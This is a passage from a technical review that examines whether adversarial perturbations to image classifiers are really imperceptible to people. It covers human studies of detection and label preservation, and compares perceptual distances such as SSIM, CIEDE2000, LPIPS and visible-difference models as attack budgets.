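The high correlations do not justify a cut-off. The researchers chose perturbation strengths that ranged from imperceptible to very annoying, and over such a range almost any measure that grows with the perturbation will rank the images roughly correctly. A claim of invisibility depends on the narrow range where people begin to notice a change, and Fezza and colleagues do not estimate a visibility threshold for any measure. Others could try with the published ratings, but none of the 360 pairs showed the same image twice, so nobody knows how often the observers would have given a 4 to identical pictures.

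### Testing attacks that claimed to be imperceptible

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested unrestricted attacks, which have no pixel budget and can recolour objects or redraw parts of a picture. Developers of these attacks have often described the results as imperceptible, including in the title of one paper. Without a budget, there is not even a norm to cite as evidence, so the claim depends entirely on what people see.

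Participants recruited through Prolific first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. In the main task, each saw 106 single images without the originals: 50 real photographs, 50 versions produced by one attack and 6 attention checks. Three checks were badly corrupted images, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more checks was excluded. Participants rated each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

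The main study covered six attacks and 346 participants, with 50 to 74 for each attack. Participants gave 17,300 ratings of real images and as many of adversarial ones. The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet images, from which Fazlija and colleagues had removed any with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing. Otherwise, participants could have correctly called some of the "real" images modified.

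Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which avoids the common mistake of treating a non-significant difference between real and adversarial images as proof that they look alike. A study may find no significant difference because it is too small to detect one. The equivalence test starts by assuming that the mean ratings differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points. An attack passes only if a difference that large can be ruled out in both directions at the 5% level.

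They based the margin on simulations that repeatedly drew 50 participants from the first three experiments and recorded how much the mean rating of real images varied. A margin of 0.2 covers about the widest variation they saw. It is an estimate of sampling noise, and is weak evidence of how large a difference would matter to an attacker or a viewer. The choice of margin made no difference, because no attack came close to passing.

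| Attack | How it alters the picture | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Adds patches of colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours whole regions | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Alters edges in the background | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
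| AdvPP | Sharpens edges, deforms the background | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Redraws the picture | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. A seventh experiment, with 50 more people, tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools a group of other classifiers. Its gap was 1.01 points, and it also failed.

AdvPP was much harder to spot than the rest. People rated its images between "unsure" and "probably modified", and became less confident about the real photographs mixed in with them. If the ratings in that experiment varied about as much as those in all six together, the gap between the AdvPP images and the real photographs is about 0.9 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues' participants had a similar sensitivity, a $d'$ of 0.9, to pixel noise at 8 levels. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose,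 but in both experiments people often missed the changes and still detected them well above chance.

The choice of classifier probably made the attacks more visible. Fazlija and colleagues used a network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, which may have required larger changes than an ordinary network would. The examples in the papers on the colour attacks look less extreme. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the difference could be due to their more robust classifier or to a favourable choice of examples in those papers. The experiment refutes the claim of imperceptibility for attacks on this classifier, but the same attacks might be less visible against a less robust one.

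Fazlija and colleagues write that an attack's success against the classifier does not correlate with its imperceptibility. Across the seven attacks, however, the more successful ones were mostly more visible, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between success rate and how modified the images looked. This suggests a trade-off, though seven attacks are too few to establish one. AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA, whose images were rated least modified, fooled the classifier only 8% and 4% of the time. Readers would miss this if a paper reported invisibility only for the successful images and left out the success rate.

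### Scores on the same images

Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with 15 image-quality scores, one attack at a time. No score tracked the ratings reliably. The highest rank correlation was 0.46, for TOPIQ on SemanticAdv images, where SSIM reached only 0.07. PSNR was the best of the 15 scores for Natural Color Fool, with a correlation of 0.15.

These values are far below the 0.94 and 0.96 that SSIM and PSNR reached in Fezza and colleagues' experiment, where observers saw the original next to the attacked image and attack strength varied greatly. In this experiment, people rated images from one attack at one setting, without seeing the original. The type of change also matters. A wall that turns from beige to pale green can look natural despite a low PSNR, while a small purple patch on a face immediately looks wrong despite a high one.

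Automatic scores that compare whole collections of images did no better. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight quality measures into one ranking, Natural Color Fool came first, although people had found it the easiest to spot.

They also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rate the images using the same instructions. It gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from four of the attacks, but to only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Rating a full set of 2,966 images cost under $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people, so such a model could be used to screen out obvious failures. It would not help confirm that an attack is imperceptible, because it mostly missed the images that people also found hardest to detect.

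### What an adequate test would have to report

Anyone claiming that a change is imperceptible has to say whether the viewer can see the original. Fezza and colleagues tested whether people saw a difference between two images, while Fazlija and colleagues tested whether an image looked like an unedited photograph. A convincingly recoloured wall could look unedited yet differ visibly from the original, so the right test depends on who the image is meant to fool.

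A study should also report the false-alarm rate, the instructions, the share of perturbed images, the size of the images and, where the researchers can control them, the screen and the viewing distance. It helps to include some perturbations that should be easy to see. If people miss those, the screens were poor or the participants were not looking, and their failure to notice the weaker perturbations is only weak evidence that those are imperceptible.

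A paper should describe the attack in as much detail as it describes how people viewed the images, including the attack's settings, the classifier, the share of images on which it succeeded, and the results for individual images. An attack that is invisible on nine photographs and obvious on the tenth may have an acceptable average, but an inspector who sees all ten will notice it.

Researchers have to decide in advance what detection rate still counts as imperceptible, then collect enough judgments to show that the true rate is lower. Half of observers notice a change at the usual detection threshold, so falling below that threshold is not enough. For example, researchers may want to show that no more than one viewer in ten notices. If participants pick the altered image from a pair and guess when they notice nothing, this limit corresponds to 55% correct. Ruling out a higher rate at the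 5% significance level, with a 95% chance of success if the change is invisible, takes about 1,100 judgments. With 100 judgments, a score of 50% would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 60%, or about one viewer in five noticing. Repeated judgments by the same person are not fully independent, so the number needed is somewhat higher than 1,100, but 50 people could provide it in one short session each.

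## Invisible changes and changes that keep the label

The experiments described so far measured how large a change must be before people start to see it. A budget may also have to ensure that people still give the image its original label. Szegedy and colleagues assumed in 2013 that a change too small to see leaves the label intact. This is a safe assumption, but a change that leaves the label intact can still be visible. For example, adding heavy grain to a photograph of a cat makes it look different, but it still shows a cat.

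The label has a threshold of its own. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the label that people give to an image $x$, or $\bot$ if they recognise none of the classes in it. For an image with the label $y$, the smallest perturbation $\Delta$ that gives it a new label has the norm

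$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \lVert \Delta \rVert : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \}$$

A viewer who can see that a 3 has become a 5 can also see that the image has changed. For a viewer who has the original, the smallest visible change is therefore never larger than $\varepsilon^*$. A budget below the smallest visible change keeps every change invisible. A budget between that size and $\varepsilon^*$ allows visible changes, some of which may make the image hard to read, but none that changes what it shows. A budget above $\varepsilon^*$ includes images for which the original label is wrong.

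| Change | Visible beside the original | Original label still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, every value moved by one level | Probably not | Yes |
| Handwritten digit, every pixel moved by 64 levels | Yes | Yes |
| Handwritten 3, 20 pixels redrawn | Yes | No, it is now a 5 |
| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple, L2 norm of 19 | Yes | No |

The last two examples come from Tramèr and colleagues, who print the pineapple next to the same goldfinch with random noise of the same L2 norm added. They call the noise imperceptible, which is doubtful. If the photograph has the usual 224×224 pixels, the noise's root-mean-square size is about 12 levels, three times the size at which people noticed FGSM on the panda. But the noisy picture still shows a goldfinch, which is enough for their argument.

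The two thresholds can be close when the original image is ambiguous. Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that already looks a little like a dog. They judge that a perturbation of only 8 levels makes it look more like a dog.

### Which attackers need invisibility

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) sort attackers into five types by what they are free to do, and look for a realistic example of each.

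| Type of attack | Example | Constraint on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | None found | Must look identical to a given original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Pirated stream of a boxing match that has to pass a copyright filter | Must still show the same match |
| Non-suspicious input | Disguise that has to pass a face-recognition camera and a guard | Must look like an ordinary face |
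| Content-constrained input | Spam sent as a picture | Must deliver an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Face lock on a stolen phone | None |

Only an attacker of the first type needs a completely invisible change, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service for which that constraint was realistic. Attackers often benefit from a less noticeable change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover. But if an invisible change doesn't work, they can try a more visible one or start from a different image.

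The usual motivating example, a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars, has the same problem. Someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since wind can blow signs over.

The second type of change must preserve the label. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, and they tolerate cropping or a recording filmed from a television. A copyright filter that misses such a copy has failed, however obvious the alterations are.

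A disguised attacker doesn't have to match their original face, because the guard has never seen it, and doesn't have to remain recognisable. The disguised face only has to look real. Fazlija and colleagues tested roughly this when they showed people single images and asked whether they looked unedited.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, well over fifty papers on defences use the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a limit set by a pixel norm. These rules come closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, the only one of their five types of attack without an example. If the rules are meant to represent a content-preserving attack instead, the norm excludes most of what real attackers do, such as cropping.

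A researcher may also use a budget to measure how often a classifier makes mistakes, without any attacker in mind. Label preservation is what matters then, because a changed answer is a mistake only if the original label is still correct.

### Asking people to name the picture

Sharif and colleagues tested directly whether altered images keep their labels. They recruited 399 people through Prolific and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten labels. Separate groups saw clean images, ordinary adversarial images, and images built to mislead people as well as the classifiers. Mądry and colleagues had trained the classifiers to resist attacks.

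The researchers used MNIST for L0. The ordinary attack came from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* and could change at most 15% of the pixels. Successful attacks changed 4.9% on average. To mislead people, a team member redrew 75 digits in a photo editor while watching the classifier's output, changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed an average of 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784.

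For the other two norms, the researchers used CIFAR-10 and the same kind of gradient attack for both sets of altered images. They steered the ordinary images towards high structural similarity (SSIM) with the original and the misleading ones towards low similarity, under the same norm limit.

| Norm and limit | Clean images | Ordinary adversarial images | Images built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
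| L0, about 4.5% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the average share of labels that participants got right. With ten labels to choose from, guessing would give 10%, so the 3% for redrawn digits means people saw a different digit. They were also nearly as confident (4.2 on a scale of 1 to 5) as people who saw clean digits (4.5).

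On CIFAR-10, confidence in the misleading images fell to about 3, from 4.3 and 4.5 for clean ones. This suggests that many of the images became hard to recognise rather than clearly showing something else. The difference matters to a defender because a classifier that still labels a 3 redrawn as another digit "3" is wrong, but nobody can say what the right label is for an image that people can't recognise.

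The main objection to the CIFAR-10 results is that the perturbation limits are too large. The L2 limit of 6 is 12 times today's standard budget of 0.5, and the L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the standard 8/255. Both allow a typical pixel value to change by more than 25 levels on the 0–255 scale.

Sharif and colleagues took their limit of 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed images, so it may not allow the same amount of change in both papers. They found no published limit for L2 and chose 6, which they considered reasonable because people named the ordinary adversarial images almost as well as the clean ones. That result is evidence about labels under one attack, but it is little evidence about visibility, since anyone with the original would notice a typical change of 28 levels.

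Sharif and colleagues concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower perturbation limits. They reply that these limits may also prevent ordinary attacks from fooling classifiers, which would leave nothing to defend against.

For 8/255, the published results contradict this reply. At 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues' strongest attack had already cut the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 classifier nearly in half. So there is at least one budget at which attacks often succeed and at which this experiment gives no reason to think that people change their answers. (How often people misname AutoAttack images at the standard budgets is a matter for the section on benchmarks.)

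The objection does not apply to L0. Redrawing the digits changed about as many pixels as an ordinary attack does, and far fewer than the 14.5% that the original attack allowed.

### When the classifier should have changed its answer

Defences usually aim to keep a classifier's predicted label the same for every perturbation within the budget. If the budget is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, a classifier that achieves this is wrong on some images, because it keeps the original label when people would give the perturbed image a new one. Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance-based adversarial examples.

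The software that makes these images takes a digit, such as an 8, and compares it with training images of other digits. It shifts and rotates each one slightly and picks the closest match, perhaps a 3. For L0, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some clusters into the 8, so that a few strokes turn it into a 3. For L-infinity, it always uses the full budget of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

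Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Limit | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, 25 pixels (median of successes) | 55% | Not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The software could give about one digit in five a new label even within the standard MNIST budget of 0.3. The best argument for that budget was that ink and background remain distinct, and these results show that the argument isn't sufficient.

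Screen brightness may explain why the hand-made changes worked so much better at 0.4. Suppose someone dims an old white stroke and adds a new one on the black background. On a screen with a gamma of 2.2 and a budget of 0.3, the old stroke emits 46% as much light as white and the new one emits 7%, so the old stroke is more than six times as bright. At 0.4, the old stroke emits 33% and the new one 13%, so the old stroke is only about two and a half times as bright.

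Tramèr and colleagues then tested an undefended classifier and five defended ones on the successful examples. On the L0 images, the undefended classifier matched people's new label 80% of the time, and the defended ones matched it 27% to 58% of the time. On the L-infinity images with a budget of 0.3, the undefended classifier matched the new label 33% of the time, and the classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained at that budget never matched it.

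Another classifier is mathematically proven to give the correct test label for 87% of the MNIST test digits, whatever an attacker does within 0.4. On all 100 automated examples at 0.4, including the unsuccessful ones, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the hand-made examples it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier will ignore some changes that people rightly take into account.

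A smaller budget reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the same experiments, even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on the invariance-based examples than an undefended network. Training with small rotations and shifts helped, but networks trained this way at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple distance can solve the problem, because finding a distance aligned with people's labels is as hard as the classification task itself. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify every image perfectly by keeping one labelled example per class and choosing the class of the nearest one.

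This proof applies only to labels. Using a distance to predict visibility doesn't require recognising dogs or digits, since people can see that two textures differ without being able to name either. Invisibility is a stricter requirement than keeping the label, but it may be easier to model in this respect.

There is less evidence from photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. They also cite work on CIFAR-10 in which perturbations of 32/255 gradually turned pictures of one class into another, and warn that some defences already aim to resist perturbations of that size. None of their examples uses the standard CIFAR-10 budgets. They say the trade-off is not yet apparent for photographs because nobody could train classifiers to resist large enough perturbations.

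### Perturbations that shift people's choices

Tramèr, Sharif and their colleagues designed images to mislead people. Perturbations computed only to fool neural networks can also influence what people choose, though the size of the effect varies greatly.

| Study | Perturbation | Viewing time | Effect on people | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 32 levels | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with a flipped perturbation | Yes, by design |
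| Veerabadran and colleagues | Up to 2 levels | Unlimited | 52% of choices followed the perturbation (chance: 50%) | Not measured, probably seldom |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 norm of 30, about 20 levels root mean square | 200 ms | About 90% of answers left the original class | Not measured, almost certainly |

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns that cut processing short. In each session, participants chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers computed the perturbations against ten networks at once to make images of one class look like the other.

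Any noise could cause errors in so short a time, so as a control the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same norm but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. The same was true of 16 of the 24 people who sorted spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who sorted the vegetables.

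In another condition, the photograph showed neither of the two classes, for example an airplane perturbed to look like a dog, and the perturbation was slightly larger, at 40 levels. People had to choose between cat and dog, and they picked the perturbation's target class more often than chance. This result is harder to attribute to poor image quality, which should not favour one wrong answer over the other.

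Elsayed and colleagues also ask whether they fooled people or changed the true class. They answer that a person with unlimited time still sees the original class, and invite readers to check this on the printed examples. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) mostly supports them. In its test of 50 people with no time limit, participants confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time with the real perturbation and 8.9% with a control, so the perturbation still had some effect. Whether a label is preserved therefore depends on the viewer too, and experimenters have to say how long people may look.

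Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. The photograph often showed something else, such as an omelette. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers perturbed one version of an image towards one class and the other version towards a second class, and varied which class they asked about. A person who always picked the noisier image would score 50%. Across the four perturbation sizes, people chose the version perturbed towards the class in question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even at 2 levels, 52% of choices followed the perturbation, a small but statistically reliable effect. A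 network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time.

An effect at 2 levels doesn't necessarily show that invisible changes can influence people. Participants would also score 52% if they saw a useful difference on only 4% of trials and guessed on the rest. The researchers designed the perturbations to keep working when the image was rotated, shifted or shrunk, which probably favours coarser patterns that are easier to see than fine noise of the same size. Without a detection test on the same images, nobody can tell whether people responded to something they could not have noticed.

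These perturbations shifted participants' preferences, but participants still made relatively few errors when naming single images, even at 16 levels. A budget of 16 may therefore preserve the label for this kind of attack without keeping the perturbation invisible.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, changed the labels people gave to images. They computed the perturbations using networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method. On Mechanical Turk, 119 people saw 224×224-pixel images for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine animal classes.

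When the researchers used a network trained at an L2 budget of 3 to make perturbations with an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original image. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and the same was true of blending the image with a photograph of the target class within the same limit.

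The norm of 30 was based on an estimate by Gaziv and colleagues that random perturbations up to that size leave people's answers unchanged. That norm is also small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. But it is ten times the L2 budget of 3 that Croce and Hein list for ImageNet, so the result does not show that labels change at the budgets researchers normally use.

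The effect was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing does not seem to explain it. The experiment did not test people with unlimited time, but if they gave the same answers, the perturbations would have changed the true label of most of these images. A classifier that still gave the original answer would then be making the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues describe. The robust networks mostly did not make this mistake, since their answers changed as people's did, but at about half the perturbation size.

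## Perceptual distances proposed in place of pixel norms

Any measure computable from two images can replace the pixel norm in an attack's perturbation budget, and researchers have proposed several that should follow human vision more closely.

### Structural similarity

SSIM, the structural similarity score behind one of the cut-offs described earlier, multiplies three factors in each small window of the image. Sen and colleagues give this formula for one window:

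$$\text{SSIM} = \left(\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1}\right)\left(\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2}\right)\left(\frac{\sigma_{xx'} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'} + C_3}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value in the window, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance of the original $x$ and the altered $x'$. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast, or how much the values vary. The third compares structure, and is high if the values rise and fall in the same places in both images. The constants keep the fractions stable in dark or flat areas. The usual distance is 1 − SSIM.

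SSIM makes some allowance for texture, but it handles the scale of a pattern badly. For stripes of plus and minus 8 levels on plain grey, with 7×7 windows and the usual constants, 1 − SSIM is 0.52 when the stripes are one pixel wide and only about 0.34 when they are 8 pixels wide. People would rank the wide stripes as the larger change, since on an ordinary desktop screen those have 34 times their threshold contrast and the narrow ones 3.7 times. The wide stripes score well because many windows fit entirely inside one stripe. In those windows only SSIM's brightness factor changes, and a shift of 8 levels at mid-grey lowers it only to 0.998.

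Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, which tested 34 image and video metrics on patterns from vision laboratories. In the detection test, a metric compares a plain field with one containing a faint grating. A score near 1 means that, at every frequency, the metric's values closely follow the grating's contrast, expressed as a multiple of the human threshold. SSIM scored 0.06 and PSNR 0.43. MS-SSIM, which also compares reduced copies of the images, scored 0.68.

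### Colour distance

Manufacturers use CIEDE2000, a formula for the perceived difference between two colours, to check displays and printed materials. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally cannot see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and can see one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

The formula can rank changes differently from a pixel norm. On an sRGB screen, raising all three colour values of grey 128 by 8 levels gives a difference of about 2.9. Raising only the green value by 8 levels gives about 6.8, because the grey takes on a green tint. The L-infinity norm is the same for both changes, and the L2 norm is smaller for the green-only change, even though that change is more noticeable.

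Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used this distance in a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Because the attack limits the colour difference instead of the L2 norm, it can change pixel values a lot where the perceived colour changes little. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, reports that the resulting perturbations had larger pixel norms but stayed imperceptible, and that they fooled other classifiers more often.

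A colour formula compares images one pixel at a time, so it gives fine noise and broad patches the same value. In the detection test, CIEDE2000 scored 0.43, the same as PSNR. An attack must also combine the differences at all pixels into one number, and the visibility bands for a single pair of colours do not apply to that total. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) partly addresses the first problem with an attack that limits distances in a perceptual colour space and keeps changes out of smooth regions.

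### Distances from network features

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what a neural network computes from two images. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through a trained classifier, such as AlexNet, and keep the outputs of several layers. For AlexNet there are five.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the outputs of all the channels as a vector and scale it to length 1. This keeps the mix of features and discards their overall strength.
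3. Multiply each channel by a weight.
4. Subtract one image's values from the other's, square the differences and add them over the channels. Then average over positions and add up the layers.

As a formula, with $o^j_{hw}$ for the scaled vector at position $(h,w)$ of layer $j$ and $w_j$ for the weights, this is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{1}{W_j H_j} \sum_{h,w} \lVert w_j \odot (o^j_{hw}(x) - o^j_{hw}(x')) \rVert_2^2$$

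where $W_j$ and $H_j$ are the width and height of the layer.

The weights are fitted to human judgements. People saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes how a small extra network predicts this choice from the two distances, while training adjusts the weights to match the predictions to people's choices as closely as possible.

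*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, found that network features predicted human similarity judgments much better than PSNR and SSIM did, whatever the network's architecture. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that a network's classification accuracy can be negatively correlated with how well its features work as a perceptual distance, and proposes a distance that needs no deep network.

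### A human study of LPIPS as a budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS in both attacks and training. They start from a true perceptual distance, which would measure how different two images look to people, and a visibility threshold that may vary by image. Nobody can calculate the true distance, so they approximate it with LPIPS, leaving out the fitted weights and taking a square root at the end. Because of the root, a bound of 0.5 on their scale corresponds to 0.25 in the formula above.

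Two attacks are designed to limit the perceptual distance between the original and altered images instead of a pixel norm. Perceptual PGD takes the step that raises the classifier's loss most for a given change in the features used to measure that distance, and moves the image back whenever it leaves the bound. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) subtracts a penalty from the loss when the distance exceeds the bound, and increases the penalty if the resulting image still exceeds it.

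Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches what people notice by asking Mechanical Turk participants whether two images were the same or different. Each trial showed one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. One image was a photograph from one of 100 ImageNet classes, and the other was an adversarial version of it. The researchers collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs. They also mixed in pairs of identical images, and participants called 4.1% of these different.

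The study covered seven attacks at three bounds each. The researchers computed each perturbation against a classifier trained to resist that attack.

| Attack | What it limits | Bounds | Pairs that people called different |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Largest change, in levels | 2, 4, 8 | 7%, 11%, 39% |
| L2 | Length, on a 0-to-1 scale | 2.4, 4.7, 9.4 | 8%, 12%, 51% |
| JPEG | Change to JPEG wave patterns | 0.06, 0.13, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% |
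| StAdv | Small local shifts of pixels | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% |
| ReColorAdv | Recolouring | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% |
| LPA | LPIPS | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% |

At the standard budgets of 4 and 8 levels, the L-infinity results give $d'$ values of about 0.5 and 1.5 when corrected for false alarms with the yes/no formula. This puts the usual threshold near 6 levels. The formula tends to understate sensitivity when people compare two images from memory, so the threshold may be somewhat lower.

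Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet and almost as high when it used ResNet-50. Even networks with random, untrained weights gave a higher correlation than the L2 norm.

A correlation of 0.94 strongly supports LPIPS as a common scale for very different attacks, which pixel norms do not provide. But the correlation describes averages, over conditions that ranged from nearly invisible to obvious, so it does not establish how well LPIPS predicts whether a person will notice the change in a particular image.

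Training against LPIPS-bounded attacks also made classifiers robust to a wider range of attacks. On the ImageNet subset, the best such classifier correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five of the other attacks, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L-infinity training. But its accuracy under L-infinity perturbations was 45%, lower than the 56% achieved by the classifier trained on them.

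Laidlaw and colleagues also write that LPA cut this classifier's accuracy to 2.4% "while remaining imperceptible". That claim goes further than their data, because at the bound they used, people called 27% of the LPA pairs different, more than six times the rate for identical images.

### Why Sen and colleagues found the opposite

In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the largest threshold was many times the smallest by every measure, and the ratio was higher for network distances and SSIM than for L2. They calculated the earth mover's distance from the images' histograms, so it ignored where a change was, and it did about as badly as the sum of all the pixel changes. LPIPS could still have done well in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, because the two experiments differed in almost every important respect.

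The most important difference is which network measured the distances. Sen and colleagues used the same network that they attacked, a problem described earlier, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet for attacks on other classifiers.

The layers differed as well. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, a list of 2,048 numbers from which the classifier computes its answer. Training tends to remove visible details from that layer if they do not help identify the object. LPIPS also includes early layers, which respond to edges and textures at particular places, much as the visual system's channels do.

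The two studies also used different stimuli. Some of Sen and colleagues' changes affected a single red value or a few hundred scattered ones, while most of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks altered the whole picture. LPIPS averages over positions, so it might well also give a conspicuous dot too small a distance.

Finally, a ratio of extremes is a harsher test than a correlation, because one badly judged kind of change can make the ratio large. Laidlaw and colleagues' table allows a rough comparison. People called about a quarter of the pairs different for LPA at a bound of 0.5 and for Perceptual PGD at a bound of 1, so LPIPS was off by a factor of about two between these attacks if both used their full bounds. That is far smaller than the L2 ratios on the panda, though it covers only two attacks rather than ten kinds of change. Anyone with Sen and colleagues' threshold images could make a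 direct comparison by calculating the images' LPIPS distances, without recruiting new participants.

### Models of the screen and the eye

LPIPS and SSIM take only pixel values as input, so an image pair gets the same score whether it is shown on a phone at arm's length or by a projector in a dark room. Visible-difference models such as ColorVideoVDP and HDR-VDP-3 also take the screen and the viewing distance as inputs. A typical model converts the pixel values into light, separates coarse patterns from fine ones and weights each by the eye's sensitivity to it. It then reduces the differences that the picture would mask and combines the rest into a score. ColorVideoVDP takes its sensitivities from *castleCSF*.

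Hammou and colleagues compared these models with simpler metrics. For metrics that cannot take viewing distance as an input, they assumed about 60 pixels per degree. Besides the detection test, they measured how well each metric predicts masking by a grating and by noise.

| Metric | Detection on a plain field | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
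| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

LPIPS predicts masking very well but does slightly worse than PSNR on a plain field. It should therefore be more reliable for noise in grass than for noise in a clear sky, where perturbations are easiest to see. A metric that matches people's ratings may still be poor at predicting detection. Most Apparent Distortion agreed best with Fezza and colleagues' observers, who rated changes on a scale from invisible to very annoying, but it is among the worst at predicting when a faint grating becomes visible.

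ColorVideoVDP's high score in the detection test is partly circular, because the model uses *castleCSF* and Hammou and colleagues also took their human thresholds from it. Developers had also calibrated both visible-difference models on similar laboratory patterns. None of the tests used adversarial noise, so they support applying these models to it only to the extent that it behaves like gratings and masks.

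Using such a model as a budget would require choosing a standard screen and viewing distance, which a pixel norm does not specify.

### Fitted to the wrong judgements?

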